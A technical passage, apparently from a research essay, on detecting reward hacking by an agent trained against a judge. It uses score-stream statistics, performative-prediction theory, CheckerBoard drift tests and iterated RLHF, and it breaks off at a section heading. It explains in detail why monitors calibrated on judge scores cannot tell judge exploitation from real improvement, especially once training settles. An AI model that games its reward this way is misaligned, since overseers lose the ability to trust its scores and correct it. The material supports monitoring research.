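In a harmless version of the two-behaviour model, the judge scores are still 0.6 and 0.9, but the second, rarer behaviour is a better way of answering, with a true value of 0.9. If each behaviour's scores also vary around their mean as they do in the original, the rarer behaviour spreads in exactly the same way, because the training algorithm uses only the judge's scores. After 15 time units, the mean judge score is 0.74 in both versions, while true quality is 0.74 in the harmless version and 0.41 in the original.

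No statistical test on the scores can tell these worlds apart. Let P_I be the joint distribution of the scores S₁, …, Sₙ when the agent is improving, and P_E their joint distribution when it is exploiting the judge. Any test, however complicated, is a function φ of the scores that gives a probability of raising an alarm. Its overall alarm probabilities are the averages of φ under the two distributions:

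P_I(alarm) = E_I[φ(S₁, …, Sₙ)] and P_E(alarm) = E_E[φ(S₁, …, Sₙ)].

If P_I = P_E, the two averages are equal, so the test detects exploitation exactly as often as it raises a false alarm on real improvement. This holds for every n, so it also covers detectors that decide after each score whether to stop. Their alarm times have the same distribution under exploitation as under improvement, so a longer record or a better detector would not help tell the two apart.

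In practice the two distributions will seldom be identical, but a small difference between them improves detection only slightly. A test's alarm probabilities under the two distributions can't differ by more than the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the distributions give to any one event. If that distance is 0.05, a test that raises an alarm in 5% of improving runs catches at most 10% of exploiting runs. A larger distance makes better detection possible. For example, exploiting outputs might all receive nearly the same score, which would reduce the variance. The team would still need to know beforehand that lower variance points to exploitation, since an agent that has become reliably good also produces uniform scores.

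Moya and colleagues prove a stronger version of the limit, in which the monitor has access to the prompts, the full text of the responses, the verifier's decisions and the policy's parameters. They compare a world in which every accepted response is correct with one in which some are hacks. Both runs start with the same policy and use the same random choices, so the first response, its reward and the resulting update are the same. The same holds at every later step, so the two records are identical. Telling the monitor that hacks exist doesn't help it find them. Swapping the correct and hacked labels of all accepted responses also leaves the record unchanged, so any guess about a particular response is right under one labelling and wrong under the other.

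This stronger result applies to a monitor with no knowledge of what makes a response correct. Moya and colleagues note that knowledge of the task can rule out some possible labellings. A person who reads a response and recognises an error uses such knowledge, but a judge score usually carries much less of it. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes judges as compressing many features of an output into one number, so a valid proof and a fabricated argument may receive the same score. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) distinguishes failures that no available signal can reveal from those that a team could detect with a monitor it has not yet installed. If the scores are the only signal, exploitation that produces the same scores as improvement is a failure of the first kind, and only a new kind of measurement can reveal it.

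### The choice of baseline

A team that can't identify the cause of a change might still want to know when the scores move unusually fast. It then has to choose what to compare the current scores with. Suppose the mean judge score rises steadily from 0.60 to 0.90 over 3,000 batches of 64 scores, or 0.0001 per batch, and the scores are uncorrelated with a standard deviation of 0.2 around the mean.

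The team can keep the initial baseline of 0.60. The average of 50 batches, or 3,200 scores, has a standard error of 0.2/√3,200, or about 0.0035. By batch 150 the mean has risen by 0.015, more than four standard errors, with 95% of the run remaining. The CUSUM detector from the earlier example is less sensitive to small rises because its allowance is 0.05, but by Siegmund's formula it would still typically raise an alarm at around batch 220, when the mean is only about 0.02 above the baseline. Any agent that learns at this rate or faster will trigger the detector, and if the team restarts it with the same baseline, it will soon raise another alarm.

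The other choice is a rolling baseline, which compares each window of 50 batches with the one before it. The trend moves the mean by 50 × 0.0001 = 0.005 between windows on average, which is about one standard error of the difference (√2 × 0.0035 ≈ 0.005). A two-sided 5% test therefore rejects in only 17% of comparisons. A Bonferroni correction for the run's 59 comparisons raises the cut-off to 3.3 standard errors, so the team can expect about 0.6 alarms over a run in which the mean score rises by half its starting value.

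Wider windows make a slow trend easier to detect, because the difference between neighbouring windows grows with their width while the standard error shrinks. Two windows of 100 batches differ by 2.8 standard errors, and two of 200 batches by 8. But a test that can detect this slope will also react to ordinary learning at the same slope, so the window width determines how fast an agent can learn without causing an alarm. ADWIN chooses the width automatically. With δ = 0.002, its usual cutting rule would find a difference once the window had grown to roughly 280 batches. It would then drop the older part and start growing again, producing about 20 alarms over the run, all correct. Page–Hinkley falls between a fixed and a rolling baseline. Its running mean rises half as fast as the scores, so with a tolerance of 0.05 it starts to accumulate evidence at about batch 1,000, compared with batch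 500 for a fixed baseline.

Rolling baselines detect abrupt changes but can miss exploitation that grows gradually. If someone replaces the judge and the mean score jumps by 0.1, the 50-batch windows on either side of the jump differ by 20 standard errors. In the two-behaviour model, if each time unit lasts 100 batches, the exploiting share goes from 1% to 99% in about 3,060 batches, and the mean judge score rises by nearly 0.3. The score rises fastest when the share reaches one half, at about batch 1,530, but even there neighbouring windows differ by only about 2.2 standard errors, which is below the corrected cut-off. By then, true quality has already dropped from 0.60 to 0.40.

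Removing the trend by fitting a smooth learning curve, then testing how far the scores depart from it, would suit a sudden change in the judge. It would miss exploitation that, in the model, also follows a smooth curve, because the fit would absorb it. Using the learning curve of an earlier, trusted run as the baseline avoids that problem, but it raises a false alarm when the agent learns faster than its predecessor and misses exploitation that happens to follow the old curve.

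## Can a test tell drift caused by the learner from drift caused by the world?

Training is only one reason judge scores might rise. Suppose an agent averages 0.8 on easy prompts and 0.5 on hard ones, and a third of its prompts are easy, so its mean score is 0.60. The mean rises to 0.70 if the share of easy prompts doubles or if training adds 0.10 to scores on both kinds. ADWIN could detect the same change in either case.

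*When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2026) reviews work on predictions that affect what they predict. It separates exogenous drift, whose cause lies outside the model, from endogenous drift, which results from using the model. Research on data streams calls the endogenous kind performative drift. This drift can make a prediction more or less likely to come true. For example, a bank that predicts a default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes the default more likely, while a hospital that predicts a readmission may arrange follow-up care, which makes the readmission less likely.

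### Why observation is not enough

A team that logs the difficulty of each prompt can resolve the example above by comparing scores on equally difficult prompts. Logging doesn't help with causes that nobody recorded. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) shows that even a complete record of features, predictions and outcomes is not, in general, enough to identify the effect of the predictions. If the bank's model always gives the same prediction for the same features, no two applicants have identical features and different predictions. Applicants with a high predicted risk may then default more often because the model is accurate, because the interest rate they were charged caused them to default, or both.

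Random assignment breaks the link between features and predictions. Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, propose giving each case a prediction of 0 or 1 by coin toss and then comparing how often the outcome occurs in the two groups. The groups have the same mix of features on average, so a difference beyond chance must come from the predictions. If the outcome occurs with probability α₀ in one group and α₁ in the other, their estimate of the number of cases needed per group is

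N = χ² · [2(α₀ + α₁) − (α₀ + α₁)²] / [2(α₀ − α₁)²],

where χ² is the test's cut-off, 3.841 at the 5% level. For probabilities of 0.5 and 0.6, N is about 190. This is optimistic, because it sets the expected test statistic equal to the cut-off, and a test with that many cases detects the effect only about half the time. An 80% chance of detection takes about 390 cases per group. Gower-Winter and Krempl use the term "regions of indistinguishability" for effects too small to detect within a given budget. With 1,000 cases per group and probabilities near one half, their formula puts differences below about 4 percentage points in such a region.

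They also tried the test on records from a fashion website that had placed recommended items at random. In the full records, position (left or right) had a significant effect on clicks in the men's section (p = 0.014) but not in the women's (p = 0.87). In random samples of 100,000 records, the test detected the men's effect 52% of the time. The only evidence that this effect is real comes from the same test on the full data, so the 52% is better evidence of how much data small effects require than of the test's accuracy.

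### CheckerBoard detection

Drift in a stream is a slightly different problem, because predictions change which cases arrive later. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues, 2024; published at AAAI 2025) introduced a test for it called CheckerBoard Performative Drift Detection. The test works on a stream of cases that each belong to one of two classes.

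The test first replaces the deployed model's predictions with a fixed pattern. It divides the range of one feature into regions and gives neighbouring regions opposite predictions, regardless of the cases' true classes. For example, if the feature runs from −1 to 1 and each region has a width of 1, every case below zero might get a prediction of 0 and every case above zero a prediction of 1. The test swaps the predictions after every trial period of, say, 1,000 cases.

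For each trial and class, the test then compares the first 100 cases with the last 100. It records the change in density of correctly predicted cases (group A) and of incorrectly predicted cases (group B). After the stream ends, it compares the two groups with a Mann–Whitney test, which ranks all the values together and checks whether one group tends to rank higher. A p-value below 0.01 counts as a detection.

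The swaps are what make attribution possible. Take the cases of one class in one region, and let w be the change in their density per trial that comes from outside. If correct predictions attract more cases of the same kind, they add a further change e. The density then changes by

w + e in trials where the imposed prediction is correct, and w in trials where it is wrong.

The difference is e, whatever the value of w, but only if outside drift is about the same in both kinds of trial. Gower-Winter and colleagues describe an exception, in which a cluster of cases drifts from one region into the next before a trial ends and the test wrongly counts the movement as an effect of the predictions. Because the swaps follow a regular schedule, an outside cycle that happened to have the same timing would also look like an effect. Random swaps would guard against that.

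### What the experiments found

Gower-Winter and colleagues evaluated the test on simulated streams of 100,000 cases, running each setting 50 times. Their simulator draws cases from clusters and, in the main experiments, raises a cluster's weight by σ whenever a case from it gets the right prediction. Detection improved with larger σ and longer trials. In a variant where only one class reacted to predictions, the test detected the drift in 72% of runs at σ = 0.001 and 94% at σ = 0.01. At σ = 0.0001 the rate was 10%, the same as with no performative drift.

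False detection rates ranged from 0% to 20% across all the experiments. Gower-Winter and colleagues call this low, but the nominal level was 1% per class. Chance doesn't explain the 20% rate, because ten false detections in 50 runs are compatible with a true rate between 10% and 34%. One possible reason is that the Mann–Whitney test assumes independent groups, but groups A and B come from the same windows, where a larger share of correct predictions means a smaller share of incorrect ones.

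Abrupt outside changes did little harm unless they occurred more often than the swaps. Gradual outside drift also had little effect in the main simulations, despite the failure case above.

The same simulations tested ADWIN and DDM, which both need a deployed model to monitor. With a classifier that guessed at random, neither detected anything reliably, because random guesses favour no region and create no feedback. With a classifier that predicted class 1 for every positive feature value, ADWIN detected the drift reliably at all but the smallest σ and did better than CheckerBoard. These streams contained no outside drift, so ADWIN only had to detect a change, not identify its cause.

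DDM failed in every scenario because it detects only a rising error rate, and correct predictions lowered the error rate by producing more cases that the model got right. A detector that tests only for falling judge scores misses drift for the same reason when an agent trains against the judge, since training raises the scores.

Gower-Winter and colleagues added simulated feedback to three public datasets to create more realistic streams. Detection was nearly perfect on the water-quality and loan-application data, except at the smallest σ. On credit-card transactions, of which only 0.172% were fraudulent, the test failed at every strength and for both classes. At that rate, about 84% of 100-case windows contain no fraud. Almost every prediction that a transaction is legitimate is also correct from the start, so the share of correct predictions can barely rise. An exploit that makes up 1%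 of an agent's outputs would pose a similar problem.

No experiment used real performative drift, because Gower-Winter and colleagues knew of no dataset confirmed to contain it. *Performative Drift Resistant Classification Using Generative Domain Adversarial Networks* (Makowski, Gower-Winter and Krempl, 2025) also reports finding no public dataset of this kind. The detection rates therefore depend on the simulator's rule for how cases react, and nobody knows which value of σ matches a real system.

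Makowski and colleagues' simulations suggest that the reaction may not stay the same for long. They trained a classifier to compensate for drift after seeing one round of it. Five rounds in, its average accuracy was 72% when the model causing the drift stayed fixed, but 64% when that model was retrained every round, because each retraining changed the drift's direction. An agent in training changes at every update, so an estimate of its effect on the stream could become outdated in the same way.

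### Detection fails after saturation

CheckerBoard has to control the predictions, but a working system also has to use its own model to make them. Gower-Winter and colleagues therefore sent a random share of cases to the deployed classifier and the rest to CheckerBoard. With the classifier that split the range at zero, the detection rate was 100% when the classifier handled no cases, 58% when it handled a quarter and 4% when it handled half.

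The checkerboard's smaller sample explains little of this decline, because the random classifier could take up to 75% of the stream before detection dropped significantly. The classifier that split the range caused its own feedback, which soon filled the positive side with class 1 and the negative side with class 0. The mix of cases then stopped changing, which is close to what the literature calls performative stability. The test measures changes in density, so it had nothing left to detect, even though the classifier had produced that mix.

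Narrower checkerboard regions, which forced some wrong predictions on each side of zero, slowed the saturation. Detection then stayed at 100% when a quarter of cases went to the classifier, but was still only 12% when half did. Gower-Winter and colleagues suggest starting with the checkerboard alone and gradually handing cases to the model. Such an intervention must begin before the model reshapes the stream, and it requires deliberately wrong predictions, which may be unacceptable in fraud detection or medicine.

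### Monitoring a risk score that prompts treatment

Hospitals face this problem when they monitor a model that predicts complications. If clinicians treat the patients with high scores, the treatment may prevent the complications the model predicted. Suppose a model gives a group of patients a 40% risk, and treatment halves their actual risk. If the model is right, only 20% of them have the complication, and the model appears to overestimate the risk by a factor of two. If their untreated risk is really 80%, then 40% have the complication, and the model appears well calibrated even though it underestimated their untreated risk.

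An obvious remedy is to monitor only untreated patients, whose outcomes the treatment did not alter. But they are mostly patients with low scores, and clinicians' trust in the model changes with experience, so the selection changes too. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, show that monitoring untreated patients can still be valid if the hospital tracks the outcome rate at each level of predicted risk, instead of overall accuracy. Write Y(0) for the outcome a patient would have without treatment, A for the treatment decision (0 means untreated) and q for the predicted risk. Either of two assumptions is then enough:

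- **Conditional exchangeability:** among patients with the same q, treatment is independent of Y(0). Clinicians may treat high scores more often, but they have no further information about who would fall ill. If they use other factors, the hospital must record them and compare patients who match on those as well.
- **Time-constant selection bias:** clinicians may use unrecorded information, but the gap between the average Y(0) of all patients with score q and that of the untreated ones stays the same over time. If untreated patients are always 5 percentage points healthier, a 10-point rise in risk still appears as a 10-point rise.

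Both also require that, given q, an untreated patient's outcome doesn't depend on earlier patients' data. Feng and colleagues therefore use separate data to update the model and to monitor it.

The detector is a version of CUSUM. For a logistic model of risk, each new term is the patient's outcome (0 or 1) minus the expected risk, multiplied by the predictors. These terms average zero before a change. The expected risk is predictable because it comes from a model fitted only to earlier patients. Like ordinary CUSUM, the detector takes the largest sum over all possible starting points, but it compares the sums by absolute size.

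A fixed threshold wouldn't suit this sum because the mix of predicted risks changes as clinicians and the model change, so Feng and colleagues use dynamic control limits. They simulate many sequences of outcomes under the assumption of no change, keeping the actual sequence of predictions. After each patient, they set the limit so that a planned fraction of the simulated sums cross it for the first time. These fractions add up to the chosen false-alarm probability for the whole monitoring period. The method controls false alarms only approximately, and they exceeded the target in simulations with a small initial dataset.

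The detector was slower when clinicians treated nearly all high-scoring patients and the change in risk was concentrated in that group, since few of them remained untreated. Retraining the model also delayed alarms, adding 80 observations to the median time to an alarm after a large simulated shift. After a small shift, it reduced the share of runs with any alarm to below 50%, often because the model had adapted before enough evidence had accumulated.

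Feng and colleagues also applied the method to 2,434 surgical records and a model that predicts nausea after anaesthesia. With the model fixed, the detector raised an alarm in late 2020, and its chart suggested that the change began in about May. The possible causes they list are new rules for anti-nausea drugs, a different mix of patients during the pandemic and the effects of the virus. The method had adjusted for treatment, but it could not distinguish among these explanations.

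### Observational or randomised data?

Neither assumption about clinicians can be verified from the records, but a hospital can avoid relying on them by randomising treatment. *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) compares randomised and observational data for a model that predicts hospital readmissions, where the treatment is a follow-up appointment. Dividing each patient's contribution by p, their probability of receiving the treatment they got, makes the treated and untreated groups each represent all patients. A patient with p = 0.25 counts four times. A hospital that randomises treatment knows p. With observational data, it must estimate p in a preliminary study and assume that it has recorded everything relevant to the clinicians' decisions. It also needs every kind of patient to have some chance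 of each treatment, which becomes less likely as clinicians follow the model more closely.

Feng and colleagues simulated three monitoring criteria with each source of data, plus a naive detector that ignored the effect of treatment. The naive detector was the fastest when risk changed for everyone and among the slowest in some other settings. Detection was faster with randomised data when the change affected patients who received follow-up, which was the rarer choice in ordinary practice. It was slower when the change affected patients without follow-up, because randomisation moved patients out of that group. The criterion that checked for overconfident predictions performed about equally well with either source and was consistently the most powerful of the three.

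These results are not a strong argument against randomising, because the simulated clinicians satisfied the assumptions that observational monitoring needs. Randomisation mainly helps when those assumptions are false.

### Interventions on an agent and its judge

None of these studies involved an agent trained against a judge, so we can only infer how their designs would transfer. The simplest equivalent is to run a frozen copy of the policy alongside the live agent, with the same prompts and judge. Suppose the live agent's mean score rises from 0.60 to 0.72 while the frozen copy's rises from 0.60 to 0.65. The frozen copy does not learn, so its 0.05 gain must come from the prompts or the judge. The other 0.07 is the effect of the live agent's updates under current conditions. Separating the effect of the prompts from that of the judge would require another control, such as having the judge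 rescore a fixed set of items.

Ordinary detectors can also handle the frozen copy's scores. These scores never enter an update, and their distribution stays fixed unless something outside the learner changes, so an average run length has its usual meaning once the team corrects for correlation. This fails if the training system selects prompts according to the live agent's progress, or if someone retrains the judge on the live agent's outputs, because the learner would then affect the copy's scores indirectly.

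Running the copy on 5% of prompts means generating and scoring roughly 5% more outputs. It also makes detection slower. The earlier CUSUM example needed about 295 scores to detect a shift of 0.05, which at this rate means 5,900 prompts, or about 92 batches of 64. A larger problem is that the copy doesn't cover everything the live agent does. If a new version of the judge overrates a style that only the live agent uses, the copy's scores don't move and the team attributes the whole rise to learning. A more recent copy would cover more of the agent's current behaviour, but replacing the copy restarts the baseline.

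The other option is to withhold updates at random. The team divides training into intervals and tosses a coin before each one to decide whether to apply or discard its updates. Outside drift affects both kinds of interval equally on average, so the difference between their average score changes estimates the effect of training. If updates add 0.005 to the score per interval and each interval's measured change has a standard error of 0.005, the team needs about 16 intervals of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the 5% level. Half the run would then produce no learning. Withholding updates less often wastes less training but requires a longer experiment.

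Once the agent saturates and stops changing, applying an update has the same result as withholding it, so the coin-toss comparison finds no difference. Comparing the live agent with a copy frozen early in the run would still show a difference in scores. But the team has to save that copy in time, just as CheckerBoard has to start before the deployed model has reshaped the stream.

Repeating such an experiment for every version of a model is expensive. In medicine, *Just Trial Once* (2025) proposes using one randomised trial to draw conclusions about later versions. This relies partly on the assumption that, for a given action, better model performance doesn't make patients worse off. For an agent whose performance is measured by judge score, the matching assumption would be that higher scores never come with lower true quality. Exploitation violates that assumption, and judge scores alone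 can't test it, even with a frozen copy or withheld updates.

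## What can a score stream hide once it has stopped changing?

Judge scores usually level off late in a training run. This can happen because the agent has learned what it can or because it has finished exploiting its judge, so a plateau does not show that nothing is going wrong. The theory of performative prediction, which studies models that alter the data they are later tested on, helps explain when such a system settles and what a settled state guarantees.

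### Models that change their own data

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021) set out the theory in *Performative Prediction*. Deploying a predictive model with parameters φ produces data from a distribution D(φ), and the function D is called the distribution map. A loss ℓ(z; φ) measures how badly the model predicts a data point z. Repeated risk minimisation is the habit of always retraining on the newest data:

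φₜ₊₁ = the φ that minimises the average of ℓ(z; φ) over data z from D(φₜ).

A model is performatively stable if this step returns the same model, so it already has the lowest loss on the data its deployment produces. A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest loss when each candidate is tested on the data that candidate would produce.

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with coins whose bias responds to a forecast. Suppose red coins land heads 70% of the time and blue coins 30%. A forecaster predicts heads with probability 0.5 + φ for red and 0.5 − φ for blue, and the forecast pushes the real probability a further φ/4 in the same direction. Retraining then gives φₜ₊₁ = 0.2 + φₜ/4. Starting from zero, φ goes to 0.2, 0.25 and 0.2625, and settles at 0.267. At that point the forecaster predicts that red coins will land heads 76.7% of the time, and they do. The optimal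 value is φ = 0.4, which forecasts 90% for red coins that land heads 80% of the time, but its average squared error is lower (0.170 against 0.179) because the exaggerated forecast makes the coins more predictable.

*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) explains that stability is much easier to check than optimality. A team can check stability by retraining one model on the data it produced and seeing whether the model changes, but to check optimality the team would need to know what data every other model would have produced.

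### When retraining settles

Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated risk minimisation converges to a unique stable model if εβ/μ < 1. The three constants describe the feedback and the loss:

- ε, the sensitivity, limits how strongly the data react to the model. If the parameters of two models are a distance s apart, their data distributions are at most εs apart. The distance between distributions is the Wasserstein distance, the least average distance that probability must move to turn one into the other.
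- β, the smoothness, limits how strongly the data affect the fit. Moving a data point by one unit changes the gradient of the loss by at most β.
- μ, the strong convexity, is the minimum curvature of the loss as the parameters vary. With more curvature, a given change in the gradient moves the best-fitting model less.

The proof uses these limits to compare two models that start a distance s apart and are each retrained on their own data. At the parameters that best fit the first dataset, the gradient on that dataset is zero, so the gradient on the second is at most βεs. Since the curvature is at least μ, the best fit to the second dataset is at most βεs/μ away. Each retraining therefore multiplies the distance between the models by at most εβ/μ. If this factor is below 1, repeated retraining leads to the same model from any starting point. In the coin example, each retraining divides the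 remaining distance by four.

Perdomo and colleagues also showed that every stable model lies within 2Lε/μ of every optimal one, where L is the fastest rate at which the loss changes with the data. A stable model is therefore nearly optimal when feedback is weak, but it can be very poor when feedback is strong.

Under the distribution map, the same model always produces the same data. *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World* (Brown, Hod and Kalemaj, 2022) lets the new distribution depend on the previous one too. The system is then at rest only if the model is the best fit to the current data and keeping that model leaves the data unchanged. This memory can make it harder for the system to settle. In one of the paper's examples, the outcome is a single number equal to 1 plus ε times its previous value plus ε times the prediction. The convergence condition without memory would allow any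 ε below 1, but here each retraining multiplies the previous change by 2ε, so the process converges only if ε is below one half.

Outside drift can have the opposite effect. *Partially Performative Prediction* (Lee and Zrnic, 2026) assumes that a share α of the data comes from a source the model can't influence. The factor becomes (1 − α)εβ/μ, so with α = 0.3 a factor of 1.2 falls to 0.84 and retraining converges. But the stable model now moves whenever the outside source does. If the stable model moves by a distance Δ every round, the retrained model can lag behind it by up to Δ/(1 − 0.84), or about 6Δ.

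### Stable mixtures

These theorems require the data to change smoothly with the model. They don't cover a school that helps only the students whose predicted chance of graduating is below a cut-off, because a tiny change in the model can change who gets help. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) removes this requirement by looking for a stable mixture of models instead of a single stable model. Each deployment uses a model drawn at random from the mixture. The mixture is stable if no single model would have had a lower average loss on the data that the mixture produced.

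They obtain such mixtures from online learning. An algorithm's regret over T rounds is its total loss minus the total loss of the best fixed model in hindsight. A no-regret algorithm's average regret shrinks towards zero as T grows, even if an opponent chooses each round's loss after seeing the algorithm's choice. Farina and Perdomo prove that an equal mixture of all the models such an algorithm produces is stable to within the average regret. Each model is fixed before its data point is freshly drawn from the distribution that model produces, so the differences between actual and expected losses average zero, however the data react. The same argument works when the data depend on the whole history of models.

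This approach can require very many deployments. For convex losses, Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, find a mixture within a tolerance η of stability after roughly d·log(1/η) deployments, where d is the number of parameters. They also prove that no method can do much better in the worst case when η is small. If εβ/μ is at most 1, averaging the mixture's parameters gives a single stable model.

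The saving has little practical use for judges, because each deployment requires training an agent against a new judge. Even with 1,000 adjustable parameters and η = 0.01, d·log(1/η) is about 4,600 training runs. Reward models have millions of parameters, and their loss is not convex.

### What does it mean for a judge to be stable?

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi apply the theory to repeated rounds of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025). In each round, people label the agent's latest outputs, a new judge learns from the labels, and the agent trains against the new judge. In the theory's terms, the judge is the predictive model, and D(φ) is the distribution of prompts and outputs from an agent trained against the judge with parameters φ. The guarantee that stability provides depends on where the judge's labels come from.

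If a judge is retrained on fresh human labels and is stable, it is the best in its class on the outputs it gives rise to, so more retraining would not correct any remaining errors. It may still be a poor judge. For example, a judge that can't open the documents an answer cites can't reliably learn to penalise false citations, however many labels it receives. Many reward models learn only which of two outputs people prefer. Their loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding 0.2 to every score doesn't change the loss. The mean score of such a judge therefore doesn't measure absolute quality, even if the judge is stable.

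The rounds are also not guaranteed to converge to a stable judge. Wolf and colleagues point out that a small change in the judge can cause a large change in the trained policy, which generally violates the sensitivity condition. They ran four rounds with a 410-million-parameter language model, small reward models as judges and a 7-billion-parameter reward model in place of human labellers. The gap between the judge's scores and the larger reward model's scores narrowed, but some overoptimisation remained after the fourth round with every design. Because the larger reward model is only a substitute for people, these results don't show how well the last judge matched human opinion.

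If the judge is frozen, no new labels can correct it. The agent still settles at a policy where no small update raises its average score minus any penalty. That condition doesn't depend on true quality, so settling is not evidence that the judge is accurate. Treating the agent as the predictive model, with the negative judge score as its loss, doesn't help, because once a set of outputs is fixed, this loss is the same for every policy, and every policy therefore counts as performatively stable.

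A judge retrained on its own labels can match them perfectly and still be wrong. If it scores exploiting outputs at 0.9, it is retrained on labels of 0.9, so the loss is zero and the judge doesn't change. The same is true of any judge, however inaccurate. Random errors also go uncorrected and accumulate. If each retraining adds an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.01 to the score for exploiting outputs, the total error after 100 rounds has a standard deviation of 0.1.

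### The two-behaviour model with a penalty

Many training methods penalise the agent for moving away from its initial policy π₀. Wolf and colleagues use the common form, in which the agent maximises the average of

r(x, y) − λ log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ).

The average of the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the current policy from the initial one, and λ is the weight of the penalty.

In the two-behaviour model, the judge gives honest outputs 0.6 and exploiting outputs 0.9, although their true values are 0.6 and 0.2. Let L be the log-odds of exploiting and L₀ its starting value, and suppose that training changes only the share of each behaviour. With the penalty, the replicator equation becomes

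dL/dt = 0.3 − λ(L − L₀).

The judge's preference for exploits raises the log-odds L by 0.3 per time unit, while the penalty pulls L back at a rate of λ times its distance from the starting value L₀. The two effects balance at L = L₀ + 0.3/λ. With λ = 0.05, the log-odds rise by 6, which multiplies the odds by e⁶, or about 403. A starting share of 1% has odds of 1 to 99, so the final odds are about 4.07 to 1 and the exploiting share is 80%.

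| Time | Exploiting share | Mean judge score | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.603 | 0.596 |
| 20 | 31% | 0.693 | 0.476 |
| 40 | 64% | 0.793 | 0.342 |
| 60 | 75% | 0.825 | 0.299 |
| 100 | 80% | 0.839 | 0.281 |
| Limit | 80% | 0.841 | 0.279 |

By time 100, the mean judge score is rising by only 0.0001 per time unit. The agent has reached an exploited equilibrium, in which judge scores are steady and high while true quality is low.

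A stronger penalty reduces the harm but also limits useful learning. With λ = 0.1, the exploiting share stops at 17% and true quality at 0.53. But if the rarer behaviour were really worth 0.9, the same penalty would still hold it at 17%, and true quality would reach 0.65 instead of 0.84.

### Why a detector finds nothing at the equilibrium

Once the policy is fixed, the scores can satisfy all the assumptions of classical change detection. Wolf and colleagues prove this for prompts drawn independently from one distribution. The agent draws each output from the same policy using only that output's prompt, so the pairs of prompt and output are independent and identically distributed. The judge applies the same function to every pair, so the scores are too. The result also holds for a language-model judge whose scores are partly random, if each score uses fresh randomness.

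A real run only approximates this, because prompts may arrive in groups and small-batch updates keep moving the policy slightly around its equilibrium. The approximation improves as the learning rate falls, and it is exact if the team stops training and deploys the agent.

Suppose the team now calibrates a CUSUM detector on the settled scores, with a baseline of 0.84 and an average run length of 10,000. Its guarantee is valid, and the chance of an alarm in the next 1,000 scores is about 10%. More generally, let α be the detector's false-alarm probability over n scores. The scores it monitors come from the same distribution as the scores used for calibration, so

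P(alarm | the agent is exploiting the judge) = α.

The distribution of scores hasn't changed since calibration, so the detector's power against exploitation is no higher than its false-alarm rate, whether it tests the mean, the variance or the whole distribution. Stricter control of false alarms makes any alarm less likely. Raising the average run length to 100,000 lowers the chance of an alarm in 1,000 scores to about 1%.

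The earlier limit on telling exploitation from improvement concerned two runs with the same score distribution, but this detector compares a single run with its own recent past. Even if exploiting the judge produced an unusual score distribution, the detector would treat it as normal because it was calibrated on those scores.

The detector can still find new changes, such as a shift in the prompts or a new version of the judge, but it may also raise an alarm when someone fixes the judge. If the corrected judge gives exploits a score of 0.2, the mean score falls at once from 0.84 to 0.28. A detector for falling scores would raise an alarm within about ten scores, even though true quality has not changed and the judge has become accurate.

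### Retraining that cycles

Some systems never settle. In an example from Perdomo and colleagues, no prediction is stable, because the outcome is 0 whenever the prediction is at least one half and 1 whenever it is lower. Retraining on the latest outcome gives predictions of 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on, each one wrong.

A judge could cycle in a similar way if each version were trained only on the latest outputs. Suppose the agent restarts from its initial policy every round and trains with λ = 0.05 until it settles. The first judge overrates exploits, so they make up 80% of outputs. The second judge, trained on human labels for those outputs, gives exploits 0.2, and the agent almost stops producing them. The third judge then has no exploits in its training data, and if it generalises as the first one did, it overrates them again. The mean judge score alternates between 0.84 and 0.60 while true quality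 alternates between 0.28 and 0.60, with quality improving each time the score falls.

A detector that restarts each round and is calibrated after the agent settles would miss this cycle. One that compares rounds would find it, but the team could easily mistake the honest rounds for the failures.

Retraining on all the data collected so far can stop a cycle. Farina and Perdomo show that in the alternating example it brings the predictions close to one half, which cuts the squared error from 1 to about 0.25 per round. In Wolf and colleagues' experiments, judges trained on the labels from all rounds also gave the best results. But judges trained on only the latest labels still did better than in the first round, so the cycle described above is possible but did not appear in those experiments.

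What happened to the agent between rounds mattered more. When each round continued from the previous policy instead of restarting, the agent could fail to recover from early overoptimisation. In one such design, its average score from the larger model stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to a loss of randomness in the agent's outputs. The two-behaviour model without a penalty shows a similar effect. If exploits make up 99.99% of outputs (log-odds of 9.2), a corrected judge that scores them 0.4 below honest outputs takes 23 time units to bring their share down to half.

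### What a baseline from before training can add

A team can avoid calibrating on exploited scores by storing a sample of scores from the initial policy. With that baseline of 0.60, the earlier CUSUM detector would raise an alarm after about 20 scores from the settled agent. A detector calibrated on the plateau can't detect this difference from the starting point. But real improvement would cause the same alarm, as it would with any fixed baseline.

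The full distribution of stored scores is more useful than their mean. If scores for each behaviour vary little, the initial scores form one large cluster near 0.6, and the settled scores form a second, larger one near 0.9. The team can then read the outputs in the new cluster to check whether they exploit the judge or are better answers.

Stored outputs and a copy of the initial policy are more useful still, because people can compare old and new answers to the same prompts. They can tell improvement from exploitation, which is impossible from the scores alone, so random human audits are the main remedy. As with the CheckerBoard test, the team has to prepare this comparison early. In the penalised model, a copy saved at time 60 would already produce exploits 75% of the time, so comparing it with the final agent would show almost no loss of quality.

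## Which sequential tests stay valid when the learner reacts to past scores?

A detector calibrated on old scores can fail once the agent changes, because its false-alarm rate depends on how those scores varied and how strongly they were correlated. A test avoids this problem if its guarantee concerns only the next score, given everything before it. The simplest way to build such a test is as a series of bets. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) traces this approach to Jean Ville's work in 1939, although most current methods date from about 2017 onwards.

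### A bet against a limit

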